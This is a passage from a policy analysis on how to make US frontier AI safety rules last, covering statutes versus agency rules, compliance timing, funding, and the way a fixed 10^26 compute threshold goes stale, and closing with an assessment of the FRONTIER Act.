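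The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors are still writing the bill.

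### Statute or agency rule

If rules collapse because their political and legal support is weak, Congress should put the main duties in a statute. Relying on a president is dangerous. In 2024, BIS proposed collecting reports from AI developers, but it never finished the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The next president could end the voluntary reviews just as easily.

A statute takes longer to pass, and Congress may take years to correct a mistake in it. Supporters may have to weaken the bill to get enough votes. The legislature that passed a statute can also change it later, as Colorado's did.

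Overriding state laws creates a further risk. A developer that breaks its safety commitments could now face penalties in California even if the federal government does nothing. If a federal statute replaced the state laws and a later president declined to enforce it, as happened with the TikTok law, developers might face no enforceable duties. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would shorten the time this could last, but three years is a long time in AI development.

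### The gap before compliance

The explanations for collapse conflict on timing, because a short gap between publication and enforcement gives companies less time to lobby but also gives the authority less time to prepare. The foundry rule had a gap of about two weeks and survived, but it mostly strengthened checks on controls that companies already had to follow. A federal audit system would need auditors, and nobody could train and approve them in two weeks.

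Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by starting the easy duties early. The EU made its duties for general-purpose models binding a year before it could fine developers for breaking them. Developers had to start complying, and by the time they could be fined, they had less reason to argue that the duties were impossible. India's payment order had a similar grace period by accident, because the Reserve Bank penalised nobody for more than two years.

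Each stage gives opponents a new date to attack. A quick start also leaves less time to find mistakes like the one Oracle reported in the Diffusion Rule's security standards. The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, so a federal law whose main duties start in 2028 would give companies only months to build their compliance around it before a new administration could abandon it.

### Agreement with allies

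The best argument for consulting allies first is the failure of key recovery, which happened partly because other governments declined to adopt matching systems. But mistakes in an international agreement can be hard to correct, as the United States found when it had to renegotiate the Wassenaar definitions of intrusion software.

Most of the frontier proposals don't need this kind of agreement. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop a Polish company from buying anything, so Poland has little reason to object. A power to block models could affect allies, because American companies supply customers there. European governments would probably want a say if Washington blocked a model their hospitals were waiting for. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring the government to share its test results with close allies. However, allied support would not protect a rule from a rival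 with leverage, as China's bargain over the Affiliates Rule shows.

### Funding the authority first

If governments can't carry out the rules they publish, that is a reason to fund an authority before its duties begin. The Justice Department's neglected data rule is the clearest example of this problem.

Money isn't enough if nobody knows how to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, argues that the framework's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. The institute says the framework's obligations are presented as a list but have to be met in sequence, because some can't start until others are finished. The EU made a similar mistake when it set the date for its high-risk duties before it had the standards.

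Delaying rules until the authority is ready is also risky, because a legislature that dislikes a rule can withhold the money to enforce it without voting to repeal it. So it makes sense to delay only the duties that need officials. A company can publish its safety framework before the government has hired anyone to read it, and journalists and rival companies can check whether the company keeps its promises.

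### A narrow scope that can widen

India's narrow order on payments lasted, while its general data bill never passed. This fits both the view that industry defeats rules and the view that badly designed rules deserve to fail, since a narrow rule provokes less opposition and is easier to get right.

California followed a similar course. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. But the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours free markets, praised the law in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

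A narrow rule may stay narrow and miss serious harms. California has at least begun to go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. But companies may fight a modest law harder if they expect it to grow.

### Duties that companies already carry out

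Several leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so they could not easily claim that such frameworks were impossible to write or ruinously expensive. An existing practice also gives officials something to enforce from the start. Both the industry and capacity explanations therefore support requiring what some developers already do.

But SB 53 requires less of developers than it may seem to. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could write a weak framework and follow it without breaking the law. Rules like this may last partly because they require so little of developers.

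In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. They want developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices, and government bodies to check the results. That makes sense only if those bodies do check, because otherwise the state is just requiring companies to do what they were already doing.

### Scheduled review

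Scheduled reviews should appeal to people who think many rules deserve to fall, because they let a government correct a mistake without abandoning the whole rule. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's main definitions. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first report is due by 1 January 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state must also start publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027, so legislators will have some evidence to consider alongside the advice.

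Scheduled reviews reopen old arguments at times lobbyists can plan for. But for a rule that is meant to last, a review is safer than an expiry date because the rule survives if the legislature does nothing. If California's legislators ignore the report, the law stays as it is, whereas with an expiry date, inaction would end it. The Clinton administration gave up its key-recovery condition on 56-bit encryption just as the two-year offer ran out.

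### How a compute threshold goes stale

The need for review is clearest with the threshold of 10^26 training operations. It appeared in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and in BIS's reporting proposal, and it is now in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers chose it to identify the most capable models. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that.

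This isn't because Anthropic left out the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include them. SB 53 also counts them, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needed C₀ operations at the start needs only

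C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to abilities that need exactly 10^26 operations on the day a government settles its rule. The last column assumes a threefold yearly improvement, in case the estimate is too high.

| Time since the government fixed the number | Example | Operations needed, sixfold | Operations needed, threefold |
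|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | SB 53, from signature to start | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 months | Diffusion Rule, from publication to compliance date | 5.5 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| 12 months | RAISE Act, roughly from signature to start | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 15 months | SB 53, from signature to first review | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 24 months | A new law that takes two years to implement | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

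If the sixfold estimate is right, a developer could have matched those abilities with 45% less computation by the Diffusion Rule's compliance date, and would need only about a ninth of the original amount by California's first review. The threshold therefore becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities before enforcement begins, and much less reliable if the government is slow to revise it afterwards.

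A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that exceed it, even if those models are well behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. A rule could therefore cover dozens of ordinary models while missing a more dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

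Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would catch about 14 to 16 models a year, a much steadier number than a fixed threshold would produce. But developers would need to know how much computation their competitors had used, which competitors often keep secret. Kaplan says public estimates of the computation used to train Claude have typically been too high.

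The effect on SB 53 is smaller than Kaplan's figures might suggest. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations. If one does, Anthropic remains a frontier developer and has to keep publishing its safety framework. But the law doesn't require a report with a new model below that threshold, even a very capable one.

### Would another number work better?

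A lower threshold would catch more of the efficient models. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices, and that the press obtained in October 2026, set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also argued that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

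Sacks is probably right that many more companies will pass 10^25 operations, as Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests. His comparison with the frontier is weaker, because if most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them.

Others would prefer a measure other than computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that computation was a reasonable guide to a model's ability when the EU drafted its Act, because the first stage of training then used 90% to 99% of all training computation. Developers now also rely on methods that current rules often fail to count, such as training a small model on a larger one's outputs.

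In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this misses the later stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A legal threshold based on loss could therefore become outdated too, and it might encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages.

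Testing the finished model would be better in principle, but a company needs to know whether a law applies before it finishes training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sensibly recommends using computation as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then using tests to decide what the developer must do. It also advises regulators to update the filter and add other measures.

### Who should be able to change the number

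| Rule or bill | Threshold in training operations | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object |
| Diffusion Rule, model weights | 10^26 | BIS, without a proposal or public comments |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26, plus a cost test | A California agency, through yearly regulations |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The California legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
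| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, by rule |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. It can therefore cover one unusually efficient model without rewriting the rule.

California has made the definition harder to change. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let an agency update it directly. The department that reviews SB 53 can only recommend changes, and legislators might take another year to adopt them. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must also consider federal definitions and align its recommendations with them. If Congress adopts an outdated number, California could end up following it.

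### The case for rules that are easy to change

Someone could object that trying to make rules last is a mistake, because governments know least about a new technology when they first regulate it. If a rule is wrong, making it durable only prolongs the harm. For example, the American 40-bit limit on most encryption exports stayed in force after 40-bit keys had become insecure. On this view, it was good that the government could drop the Diffusion Rule quickly.

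Singer and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI makes this dilemma worse because a rule can become outdated within a year or two.

The usual answer is to keep the duty constant and the technical details adjustable. A statute could require developers to test whether their most capable models can help someone build a biological weapon, and to report the results. An agency could decide which tests to accept and replace them as better ones appear. Developers would know the duty was permanent, and officials would not have to enforce obsolete tests.

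Letting officials revise technical details works well for test methods and reporting forms, but less well for thresholds, because thresholds determine which developers the law covers. An official who raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 operations could exempt every developer from the law without repealing any of it. Small technical revisions also attract little public attention, which helps well-organised companies more than anyone else.

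Congress could let the agency lower the threshold or add individual models quickly, but require a public proposal, stated reasons and court review before the agency raises it. The agency would also have to review the threshold every year. These rules favour keeping models covered, so they would place some unnecessary burdens on developers of ordinary models. That seems acceptable if the duties are light, but less so if the law lets the government block a release.

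### How the FRONTIER Act measures up

The FRONTIER Act is detailed enough to assess against these choices. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes three main requirements. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed auditors to assess how they manage risk. An under secretary of commerce would write the rules, license the auditors and evaluate incident reports.

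| Design choice | What the bill does | Likely effect on durability |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Puts the duties in federal law but leaves important details to Commerce | Good for publishing frameworks, weaker for audits |
| Gap before compliance | Audits have to wait until Commerce licenses auditors | Gives opponents time to attack the audits |
| Agreement with allies | Regulates American developers and doesn't ration foreign sales | Little friction |
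| Funded authority | Gives the work to Commerce, which will need money from Congress | Uncertain |
| Narrow scope | Covers models above 10^26 operations and asks more of larger developers | Good |
| Existing practice | Builds on frameworks and model reports, but licensed audits would be new | Good, except for audits |
| Review | Lets Commerce adjust the threshold by rule | Depends on who runs Commerce |

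The publishing duties would probably last. Large developers already have to publish similar frameworks in California, so they would gain little by fighting a federal version. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the sponsors also want uniform standards instead of differing state rules, which gives companies a reason to support the law.

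The audits are in more danger because Commerce would have to decide what auditors must check and who qualifies before the audits could begin. It has left this kind of work unfinished before, as with its rules on help for foreign spy agencies. An under secretary who disliked the audits could also stop them by licensing no auditors.

If the audits started, they might become hard to remove. Auditing firms would have hired staff and won clients, and would lose business if Congress repealed the requirement. They would give the law organised defenders, which Patashnik found important in reforms that lasted. The first year or two would therefore matter most.

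The compute threshold could also be outdated by the time the rules are finished. The sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and Commerce finished its rules a year later, developers could by then match the abilities of a 10^26 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, at the sixfold rate. A lower threshold would cover more developers, but the bill reserves its heavier duties for large ones. If it keeps the $500 million revenue test from the Great American AI Act, most start-ups would escape those duties whatever the compute threshold, and so would a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, however dangerous its models were.

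Four changes would make the bill more likely to last:

- Start the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents on a fixed date in 2027, whether or not Commerce has written its rules.
- Provide several years of funding for the under secretary's office in the same law.
- Let Commerce add an efficient model below the threshold, but make it justify any increase in the threshold in court.
- Keep state frontier laws in force until the federal audits have begun.

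Industry would resist the last change most, because uniform national rules are much of what companies would gain from the bill. But the change would also give companies a reason to want Commerce to finish its rules, since they would face several sets of state requirements until it did.
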